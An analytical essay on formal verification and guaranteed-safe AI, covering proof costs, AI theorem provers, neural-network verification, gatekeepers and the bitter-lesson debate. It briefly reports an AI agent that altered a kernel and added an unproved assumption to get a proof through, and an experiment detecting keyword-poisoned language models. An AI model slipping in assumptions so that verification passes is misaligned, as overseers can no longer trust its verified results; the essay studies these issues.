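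Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. Every line has to follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules, so a checker looks at each line only once. The author has to choose the lines, and with ten plausible choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. The checker still reads only 20 lines. In Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, a small part called the kernel does the final check. If the kernel is correct, a mistake anywhere else, including in the AI that wrote the proof, can waste time but can't make Lean accept a false theorem.

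### What proofs used to cost

seL4, one of the best-known verified programs, is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and the communication between programs. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the kernel has about 10,000 lines of C code and its proof about 480,000 lines. The kernel's developers needed two person-years to design and write it, eleven to prove it correct, and another nine to improve their proof tools.

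CompCert, a verified compiler for C, took only three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why it took less work than the microkernel. A compiler is correct if the program it produces behaves like the program it was given, but a microkernel has no such short definition of correctness. A compiler also works in separate passes, each with its own proof, while the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on each other. A power grid would probably resemble the microkernel in both respects.

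DARPA's HACMS programme tested whether such proofs stop real attackers. At the start, a red team of professional hackers took over the programme's quadcopter in mid-flight. Researchers then rewrote much of its software and proved that it had no memory errors, dropped every message without valid credentials, and eventually acted on every valid message that reached it. The red team got six weeks and the full source code, but could not break in remotely.

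For the next, harder test, the researchers added unverified camera software that ran on Linux, and used seL4 to separate it from the security-critical code. They then gave the red team full administrator access to the Linux side on both the quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. After another six weeks, the team had not escaped from the Linux side or disrupted either aircraft. When it attacked the quadcopter from inside during one test flight, the camera software failed completely, but the quadcopter kept flying.

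This is strong evidence that proofs about a small core can protect a larger system that nobody has fully verified. However, HACMS excluded attacks that need physical access and assumed the hardware was correct. An attacker could still jam the radio.

### How an AI prover works

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof to automate the search for proofs. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how it works:

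1. A person or an AI writes the statement in Lean, for example "for all P and Q, if P and Q, then Q and P".
2. Lean lists the current assumptions and the goals that remain.
3. A neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests several next steps, called tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof will need.
4. Lean tries each tactic. It rejects those that fail and works out the new assumptions and goals for the others.
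5. A search program repeats steps 2 to 4, concentrating on the most promising branches.
6. When no goals remain, the kernel checks the complete proof.

In the example, the first tactic assumes "P and Q", which leaves the goal "Q and P". The second splits this goal into two goals, Q and P. Both follow from the assumption, so no goals remain.

AlphaProof's network learned first from about 300,000 steps in human-written proofs, then from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Even mistranslated problems were useful practice, because they still produced statements to prove or disprove. Each tactic subtracted one point from the score, so shorter proofs scored higher. Lean checked every proof before the network learned from it,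 so invalid arguments did not count as successes.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, and trains on those. This takes far more computation:

| Average computation per problem | High-school competitions | Past Olympiad problems | Undergraduate Putnam competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one chip | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours on one chip | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
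| 500 chip-days, with variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after experts had written the problems in Lean by hand. Each solution took two to three days. Together with a separate geometry system, AlphaProof scored enough points for a silver medal. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Seed-Prover and its geometry program solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad.

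Those results are already dated, because by 2026 researchers were using general-purpose coding agents to write very long formal proofs without the 80,000 chip-days of special training that AlphaProof needed. Competition problems are also unusually self-contained. Hubert and colleagues point out that these problems draw on a fixed library of known concepts, while research mathematicians have to keep adding new ones. Proofs about large programs present a similar difficulty.

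### From short functions to whole projects

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, tested AI models on 189 small programming tasks in Lean, with a median solution of nine lines. OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and a good specification for 52.3%, but it found proofs for 4.9% with one attempt per task. The best specialised prover found proofs for 20.1% when it could use Lean's error messages to revise each proof up to 64 times.

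Bursuc and colleagues gave models a formal specification and had them write both the code and the proof. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust), and 27% in Lean. The rates differ partly because Dafny and Verus search for much of the proof automatically and need only hints, while in Lean the model has to supply the steps.

Proofs about short programs have since become much easier to produce. According to *VeriBase* (2026), an AI agent working with Lean verified 3,835 of 4,191 programming exercises, or 91.5%. We can't compare this directly with o3's 4.9%, because the tasks differ and o3 had only one attempt. Feedback from the verifier makes a large difference. On DafnyBench, where a model has to add missing proof hints to 782 programs, GPT-5.5 succeeded 54.6% of the time in one attempt. *AxDafny* (2026) raised this to 88.9% by letting the same model revise its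 work up to 15 times.

The 91.5% score is not a general success rate for short programs, because scores vary widely between benchmarks. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) notes that the best published end-to-end score on one part of the VeriContest benchmark was 5.51%, also by GPT-5.5.

Real software consists of many functions that depend on each other, so *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 43 projects adapted from real software, with 2,705 specifications in total. Agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight.

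The average project has 63 specifications. If an agent had an independent 87.3% chance of proving each one, it would prove all 63 only about once in 5,000 attempts. The failures must therefore cluster. Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications in a project typically depend on the same few missing *invariants*. An invariant is a fact that stays true while a program runs, for example that the money in a bank's accounts equals deposits minus withdrawals. Agents that completed a project nearly always built a shared library of intermediate results, while unsuccessful ones often tried to prove each specification separately.

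Newer models or more time would probably improve these scores. But Vero includes almost no concurrent software, in which several processes run at once and can interfere with each other. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports the same omission in benchmarks for the proof language Coq, and describes concurrency as one of the main obstacles to verifying real software.

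### An operating system in 102 days

The most impressive result so far includes concurrency. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. Their proof covers eight processor cores running at once, the file system, power failures and much of the hardware's detailed behaviour.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
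|---|---|---|
| Code | About 10,000 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Proof | About 480,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 48 | 240 |
| Work on the proof | 11 person-years, plus 9 on tools | 102 days for two researchers, including tools |

Even if both researchers worked every day, this would be less than one person-year. The two systems aren't equivalent. Industry uses seL4, and its developers have also proved that it can keep programs from leaking information to each other, which the xv6 proof doesn't cover. But xv6 wasn't designed for verification, and Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing code because it is so much harder. The work also uncovered ten bugs in the kernel.

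One of the theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the computer can respond only with "hello world" or one of several listed errors. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the computer will respond at all.

The researchers still had to supply most of the ideas. The agents wrote specifications about individual blocks of data on the disk until the researchers made them use concepts such as "file" and "directory". They were also poor at working out which process controls which data. Some kept adding intermediate results for days without getting closer to a proof. One altered the kernel and added an unproved assumption to get around a bug it had not recognised. The researchers' instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

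The researchers also nearly missed an error in what they had proved. Their theorem about crashes assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, which made it useless. An agent had recorded this in a long document that they had not read in full. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes similar errors in security software that agents wrote and verified, including an encoder that passed the proof check but worked for only one set of parameters.

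The most important saving in labor may be in maintenance, because even a small change to a program can invalidate its proof. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) notes that people still do most of the proof work on seL4 and continue it as the kernel changes. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the xv6 code, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours.

### Proofs about neural networks

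Proving something about a neural network is much harder. An annual competition compares tools that attempt this. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A common property is that no small change to the pixels of a particular image changes how the network classifies it. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

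The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on the network's output and splits the problem into cases when those limits are too loose. Suppose a network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Interval arithmetic gives each term a range of 0 to 1, so it can only show that the sum is at most 2, and the proof fails. If the tool treats negative and positive x separately, one term is always 0. The output is then at most 1 in both cases, which proves the claim. But the number of cases can double with every split, so a network with 300 such terms could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

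The competition's benchmarks include ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 parameters each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million. A proof that VGG-16 classifies one photograph reliably covers only slightly altered versions of that photograph. Hatfield-Dodds's objection about language models still stands, because a model with 3 billion parameters is more than 20 times as large as VGG-16, and people want guarantees about far more than slightly altered inputs.

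*Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that proofs about networks often treat their parameters as real numbers, although computers round numbers. In ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. The result can therefore depend on the order of the calculations, which may differ between chips.

This causes problems in practice. Earlier rules of the competition allowed counterexamples that violated the specification by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could find a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules are stricter, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on different systems.

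Hatfield-Dodds goes too far, though, when he calls conclusions based on real numbers "completely irrelevant", because engineers can leave a margin for rounding. If the output must not exceed 3 and rounding changes it by at most 0.001, it is enough to prove that the real-number version never exceeds 2.999. Proving the 0.001 limit is difficult for a network that performs billions of operations, because small errors can accumulate.

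### Checking outputs and learning certificates

A gatekeeper avoids much of this difficulty because it verifies a network's outputs rather than the network itself. AlphaProof works the same way, since the kernel checks every proof the system finds. The computation needed for the check depends on the length of the proof, not the size of the network. But this approach works only for outputs that a program can check, such as proofs, code or an operating plan for a pump.

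A controller that acts many times a second can't wait for a new proof each time. Engineers can instead look for a single function that serves as a certificate for all its future actions. A *Lyapunov function* gives every state of a machine a number, which is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step. Suppose x is the difference between a tank's temperature and its target, and the controller halves this difference every minute. Then V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function, because

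V(x/2) = x²/4 < x² for every x except 0

The temperature therefore approaches its target from any starting point. If it starts within 8°C of the target, it stays within 8°C. This one line covers infinitely many starting temperatures and unlimited time.

For a more complicated machine, engineers can train a second neural network to act as V. Instead of trusting its training, they have to prove that V falls after every step from every state in the machine's operating range. When the controller is also a neural network, the verifier has to analyze both networks and the model of the machine together, so the limits on network size apply again.

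Checking only the next command while the machine is running takes less computation, just a few calculations per step. If the model predicts that the command would not lower V, a backup controller takes over, so there must be a backup command that does lower V. Both versions need a state that engineers can describe in numbers and a model of how it changes, and nobody has either for a conversation between an AI and a person.

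### A year of ordinary updates

Proofs about short programs with clear specifications are now fairly cheap to produce, and two experts with AI agents can verify a small operating system. This still requires expensive expert time, because the experts have to choose the concepts and invariants. Proofs about the largest neural networks are still not feasible. A prover that needs two or three days per problem, as AlphaProof did at the Olympiad, is also too slow for a gatekeeper on a power grid whose operators have to act within minutes.

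A convincing demonstration would use software that millions of people already rely on, such as a web server. AI agents would prove its main security properties, including those that involve concurrency. They would then keep the proofs valid through a year of ordinary updates by programmers who are not proof experts, while a red team attacked the running software. The researchers would publish the computing cost and the hours of work by proof experts. If the experts had almost nothing to do after the first few months, cost would no longer be a good argument against verifying important software, but it would remain one if they had to redesign the invariants after every major update. ARIA's new focus on verified software could lead to a demonstration like this.

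AI that controls physical machines needs a separate test, for example on a section of a real electricity grid. The gatekeeper would need a proof for each plan before the operators had to act, and the proof would have to account for rounding on the chips in use. The researchers should also report how many safe plans the gatekeeper blocked because no proof arrived in time.

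## Would such systems keep up with end-to-end neural ones?

Easy-to-produce proofs won't help much if checked systems perform far worse than unchecked ones. A company that kept its gatekeeper might lose customers to one that didn't. How serious this problem is depends on the design. In GS AI, the AI behind the gatekeeper can be an end-to-end neural system, so the disadvantages are the time the check takes and the good plans it blocks. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to run code instead of a network is more likely to fall behind, because the code has to match the network's ability.

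### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known argument that hand-built knowledge loses. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, describes a pattern that he finds throughout 70 years of AI research:

1. Researchers build what they know about a problem into their AI.
2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
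4. The breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which puts more computation into search and learning.

This happens because computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. In a chess position with about 32 legal moves, that lets a plain search look one move further ahead, but it doesn't make a hand-written rule about pawns any more useful.

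In one of Sutton's examples, a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with hand-coded knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

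Sutton also argues that space, objects and other agents are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods for discovering this complexity, not their own simple ideas about it. He still held this view in 2025, when *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a Scientific American article that first appeared in Nature, quoted him as saying that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Most of his colleagues seem to disagree. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to reach human-level intelligence, the vast majority said no.

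The history is good evidence about hand-written advice, but it doesn't show that systems using explicit symbols perform worse than end-to-end neural ones. In chess, computation replaced human ideas about how to play well, but programs kept the explicit rules. The program that beat Kasparov searched through moves using the exact rules of chess, which people had written down. According to Scientific American, today's best chess program, Stockfish, still combines a neural network with an explicit tree of legal moves.

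A safety specification defines what the AI must avoid and leaves the method open, like the rules of chess rather than advice on how to play. Sutton's argument applies more to world models, because nobody has a complete set of rules for something like a city's traffic. If people can only audit a fairly simple model, the gatekeeper can only approve plans whose effects that model covers. People could then use the AI for fewer things, even though it would be as capable as any other.

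### Who writes the formal models?

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the bitter lesson favours methods that scale with computation, such as learning and search, over hard-coded heuristics. An AI that writes formal models and looks for proofs relies on both methods, so better AI should produce better formal models. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning strand partly because it came to expect general AI models to acquire such abilities anyway.

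This is a good answer for writing models and finding proofs. But Ammann doesn't want to automate the modelling completely, because an AI's mistakes or bad intentions could then corrupt the model. She wants people to be able to audit it, and more computation doesn't help them read faster. If AI agents write 50,000 lines of a model per day and the auditors can check 1,000, faster chips will only increase the number of unchecked lines.

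Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can beat machine learning at what machine learning does best, which is a narrower claim than Sutton's. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he would happily use software where it does better, but he expects that people will still need neural networks for some tasks and will face the risks those networks bring. His claim is close to true by definition, so the important question is how many such tasks remain.

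An experiment at the Alan Turing Institute gives some idea of where such systems might keep up. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the parameters of small neural networks without training them or using tools. For one task, recognising handwritten digits, Astra had to rely on explicit ideas about what digits look like, so it designed detectors for strokes, bars and the insides of loops, and matched them against several versions of each digit.

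| Method | Test images recognised |
|---|---|
| Astra's hand-designed networks (average of three) | 49.6% |
| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| A network of the same shape, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra's explicit knowledge of digits did much worse than a few lines of averaging code, even though Astra is a very capable AI. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Astra never saw the images, but Sutton and Hatfield-Dodds would both predict this result.

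Explicit rules did much better at Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball. Goworek and colleagues also asked models for ordinary Python programs that play it, and Claude Opus 5's program scored 580. The researchers who first tried Astra on this game had trained a network by trial and error for 500 million steps, and it scored 25. That baseline was probably weak, because another team reports about 679 for a well-tuned version of the same training method, though that team may have counted scores differently. So a program can roughly keep up at Breakout. The game suits programs because a few rules, such as "move to where the ball will land", are enough to play well, and because this version gives the positions of the ball and paddle as a grid of zeros and ones, so the program doesn't have to recognise them in a picture.

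### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

The two approaches have competed most directly in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry is a hybrid in which a symbolic engine derives everything that follows from a diagram and, when it gets stuck, a neural network suggests something to add. For example, adding the midpoint of an isosceles triangle's base helps prove that two of its angles are equal, because it splits the triangle into two identical halves. In Google DeepMind's test on 30 Olympiad problems, the engine solved 14 by itself, 18 with hand-written heuristics for what to add, and 25 with the network's suggestions. The learned suggestions worked better than the hand-written heuristics, as Sutton would expect, but the symbolic engine still did the deductions.

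In 2024, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. For the 2025 Olympiad, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limits. Unlike AlphaProof, these models did not need days of computation or problems translated by hand into a formal language. But Seed-Prover and its geometry program, which work in formal languages, also solved five. The end-to-end systems had caught up with the hybrids within a year, but had not passed them in the number of problems solved.

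The formal systems kept one advantage, because Lean checks their proofs automatically, while people had to read the ordinary-language solutions to find out whether they were right. The choice between the two is also less stark now that developers can have the strongest general language model write a formal proof. Mathematics suits this best, because a proof checker has a complete set of rules and needs no world model.

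Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games without instructions, show how hard it is to separate the contributions of a hybrid's neural model and its explicit world model. Rodionov's agent plans with a Python model of each game. Its average score rose by nearly 17 points when he replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 and kept the method the same, so the gain came from the better neural model. Measuring the explicit world model's contribution requires running the same neural model with and without it. Comparing a hybrid with a different neural model running unaided mixes the two effects.

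Hybrids have a clearer advantage when data or energy is scarce. Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, built a system that uses a network to recognise objects and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She told Scientific American that a purely neural system needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. Hers needed a tenth as many, and reached 92% with a hundredth as many. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, reports a comparison in which a hybrid used almost a hundred times less energy than its neural rivals, but he points out that its designers had built it for that job. Marra and colleagues add that some hybrids trained on small sorting or graph problems also solve larger ones.

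None of this refutes Sutton, who says in the second step of his argument that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. That short-term help matters to a factory that has only 7,000 labelled images and has to choose a system this year.

### Are coding agents already neurosymbolic?

Gary Marcus thinks neurosymbolic systems have already beaten purely neural ones. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he gives that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and argues that it is neurosymbolic. His evidence is leaked source code, which includes a 3,167-line file made up largely of if-then conditions, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He also classes AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry as neurosymbolic, along with any language model that runs code, because running code hands part of the work to a symbolic system.

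This is a reasonable use of the word in its broad sense, but a sense that broad makes the victory less meaningful. Nearly all large programs contain hundreds of if-then conditions, and most software that lets people use a neural network would qualify. The leaked file shows that Anthropic put conventional code around its model, but not how much worse the product would be without that code. It also doesn't support Marcus's further claim that scaling isn't what made Claude Code better.

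The experiments at the Alan Turing Institute offer some evidence for each side. Every model that Goworek and colleagues tested scored higher at the games when it wrote a Python program than when it wrote its strategy directly into a network's parameters. Explicit code was the better medium, which supports Marcus. On the other hand, Claude Opus 4.5 mostly couldn't write good programs in late 2025, and Opus 5 could by July 2026. The symbolic part improved because the neural part did. (The researchers suspect that further training on coding tasks was responsible, rather than a larger underlying model, though they can't see how the companies train their models.)

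Advocates of symbols can therefore say that Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, were right to reject the idea that scaling is all anyone needs. Advocates of scaling can answer that nobody programmed these systems with knowledge of the tasks. A general network learned to write different symbols for each task, which is very close to what Sutton recommended. Marcus has also had to soften his position somewhat. *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) predicted that generative AI would "soon flame out", though not disappear, but he now praises a product with generative AI at its centre.

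This argument about names settles very little about safety. A Python script that deletes a hospital's records is a symbolic program that the computer will carry out exactly. If a coding agent's outer loop contains the rule "run a command only if the user has approved it", a verifier might prove that the loop always obeys the rule. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the commands are harmless or that the user understood them. Marcus himself calls Claude Code's symbolic part "a mess" and says hybrids are only a starting point for trustworthy AI. A coding agent has a guarantee only if someone adds a specification and a verifier.

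### Turning trained networks into code

Tegmark and nine colleagues have tried on a small scale to extract what a network has learned as code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, present MIPS, a program that converts recurrent networks into Python. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and after each item updates a set of numbers called its hidden state. MIPS works in four steps:

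1. Train networks of different sizes, and look for the smallest that does the task perfectly.
2. Rewrite its parameters in a simpler form that computes the same thing.
3. Sort the hidden states into clusters, and work out which whole numbers or bits they stand for.
4. Search for short formulas that reproduce the network's behaviour on these numbers, and put them into a Python program.

For the third step, suppose a hidden state only ever takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the network is storing the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 and then increased by 0.2.

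An experiment with binary addition carried out Tegmark and Omohundro's whole plan on a small scale. After a network had learned to add binary numbers, its hidden states formed four clusters, which represented the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. MIPS produced a program that adds by the method children learn at school. The researchers then used Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including pairs nobody had tested.

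MIPS succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The networks were tiny, with a hidden state of a single number for 16 tasks and 81 numbers at most. Michaud and colleagues had also left out every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so in all 30 failures MIPS was unable to convert a network that worked. It couldn't extract a program for finding the largest number so far, or for telling whether a number is even. It failed on some networks because they stored information on a continuous scale instead of in separate clusters.

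Python code isn't always readable either. MIPS's program for adding the last five numbers was correct without the second step, but it was full of constants such as 483 and −187. With that step, the program's final line was a + b + c + d + e.

Later work has moved on to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate a small transformer into a programming language whose operations mirror the transformer's, then delete everything that makes little difference to its answers. For a four-layer model that finds the most common letter in a text, the deletions cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

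Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. Extraction worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which the models handled the longer inputs, and for 9 of 14 formal languages. It failed for every model that couldn't handle the longer inputs. This is encouraging because it suggests that networks that have learned a reliable rule are easier to read. But they count an extraction as successful if the program agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs. A proof about the program might therefore not hold for the network on up to one input in ten, so people would have to run the program instead of the network to rely on the proof. The researchers consider it unlikely that a whole language model could be turned into such a simple program, though parts of one might be.

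Other researchers design the network from the start to be easier to convert into programs. *Weights to Code* (2026), for example, extracts readable programs from an architecture called the Discrete Transformer.

Goworek and colleagues gave Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the parameters of a network that plays Breakout, and each model wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. This is the most striking recent result, but it is less general than it looks because the network was already a program. Astra had written it as a set of on-off switches that used only 815 of its 20,486 parameters.

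Networks trained in the normal way were much harder for Astra to interpret. The researchers trained some on three new games, including one in which the player hits moles as they pop out of holes. Astra identified where the nine holes were from the parameters alone, but failed to identify that the player hits a mole by choosing the action that normally does nothing.

They also tested whether Astra could find sabotage. They trained pairs of language models with 190 million parameters each, poisoning one model in each pair so that a certain keyword made it write gibberish. Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten runs when the poison had been present throughout training, and in seven of ten when the researchers had added it at the end, which could be luck. It never found the keyword or worked out what the poisoned model did, which an auditor needs to know. These results are preliminary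 and come from a three-day project. The evidence supports replacing a small network with code when the network has learned a short algorithm, but it gives little reason to expect that this would work for a frontier model.

### What a check costs, and who pays for it

Adding a check doesn't always make a system perform worse. The constraint layer that Ahmed and colleagues tested on Warcraft maps found the best route far more often than an ordinary network did. But that layer constrained only the output. According to Marra and colleagues, certifying each decision of a running system can take far more computation than guiding it during training, and reasoning about distant consequences adds to the computation. When full certification takes too long, designers can save time by accepting a weaker guarantee, such as one that only bounds the probability of failure, covers only some components, or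 holds only under certain operating conditions.

Whether anyone accepts the cost depends largely on who would pay for an accident. Suppose an AI could save the operator of an electricity grid £10 million a year, but a gatekeeper blocks 30% of its plans and reduces the saving to £7 million. Without the gatekeeper, the AI would have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a blackout that costs £10 billion. The expected damage is £10 million a year, so society should give up £3 million to prevent it. But if the operator would have to pay only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is £1 million, and it saves money by leaving the gatekeeper out.

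In passenger aviation, regulators have closed off that option. American and European authorities accept DO-178C as the standard for airborne software. It grades each program from A to E by how severe the effects of a failure could be, and requires the most evidence for grade A. Airlines can't buy a cheaper airliner that skips this, so manufacturers compete only with others who bear the same cost. Manufacturers can use formal proofs as part of the evidence, but the standard also relies heavily on testing and reviews. Aviation is therefore good evidence that an industry will pay for assurance when it has to, but weaker evidence that it will pay for proofs. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* cites railways and autonomous vehicles as other areas where GS AI methods already have uses or soon could.

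Reusing a world model and specification should lower the cost per system. If they cost £20 million to build, and checking each new AI against them costs £1 million, the first checked system costs £21 million, but ten cost an average of £3 million each. This works for a power grid, whose physics stays the same from one AI to the next. A general assistant that people use for something new every day offers much less to reuse, and no regulator makes its competitors bear the same costs.

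### A comparison that would have to run for years

Sutton's claim is about the long run, so a single contest can't settle it. Each year, researchers could have the best available AI plan the operation of a simulated power grid, once freely and once behind a gatekeeper, and measure the share of the AI's savings lost to the gatekeeper. AI systems could write any amount of the world model, but the number of human auditors would stay the same. If the share lost stayed small or shrank as the AI improved, Ammann would be right that advances in learning and search can also advance formal methods. If it grew because the best plans increasingly depended on things the audited model left out, Sutton's bitter lesson would apply here too.

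Hatfield-Dodds's claim needs a different, cheaper test. Astra had to write its digit recogniser without seeing any images. Researchers could instead give an AI all 60,000 images and ask for a readable, ordinary program of at most 1,000 lines, without long tables of learned numbers. If such programs came close to the trained network's 96.7% accuracy, and later came close to networks at recognising pedestrians in street scenes, there would be much less that only a network can do. If they stayed near the 82% that simple averaging achieves, designers would have to keep the network for perception and apply their guarantees to the system around it.
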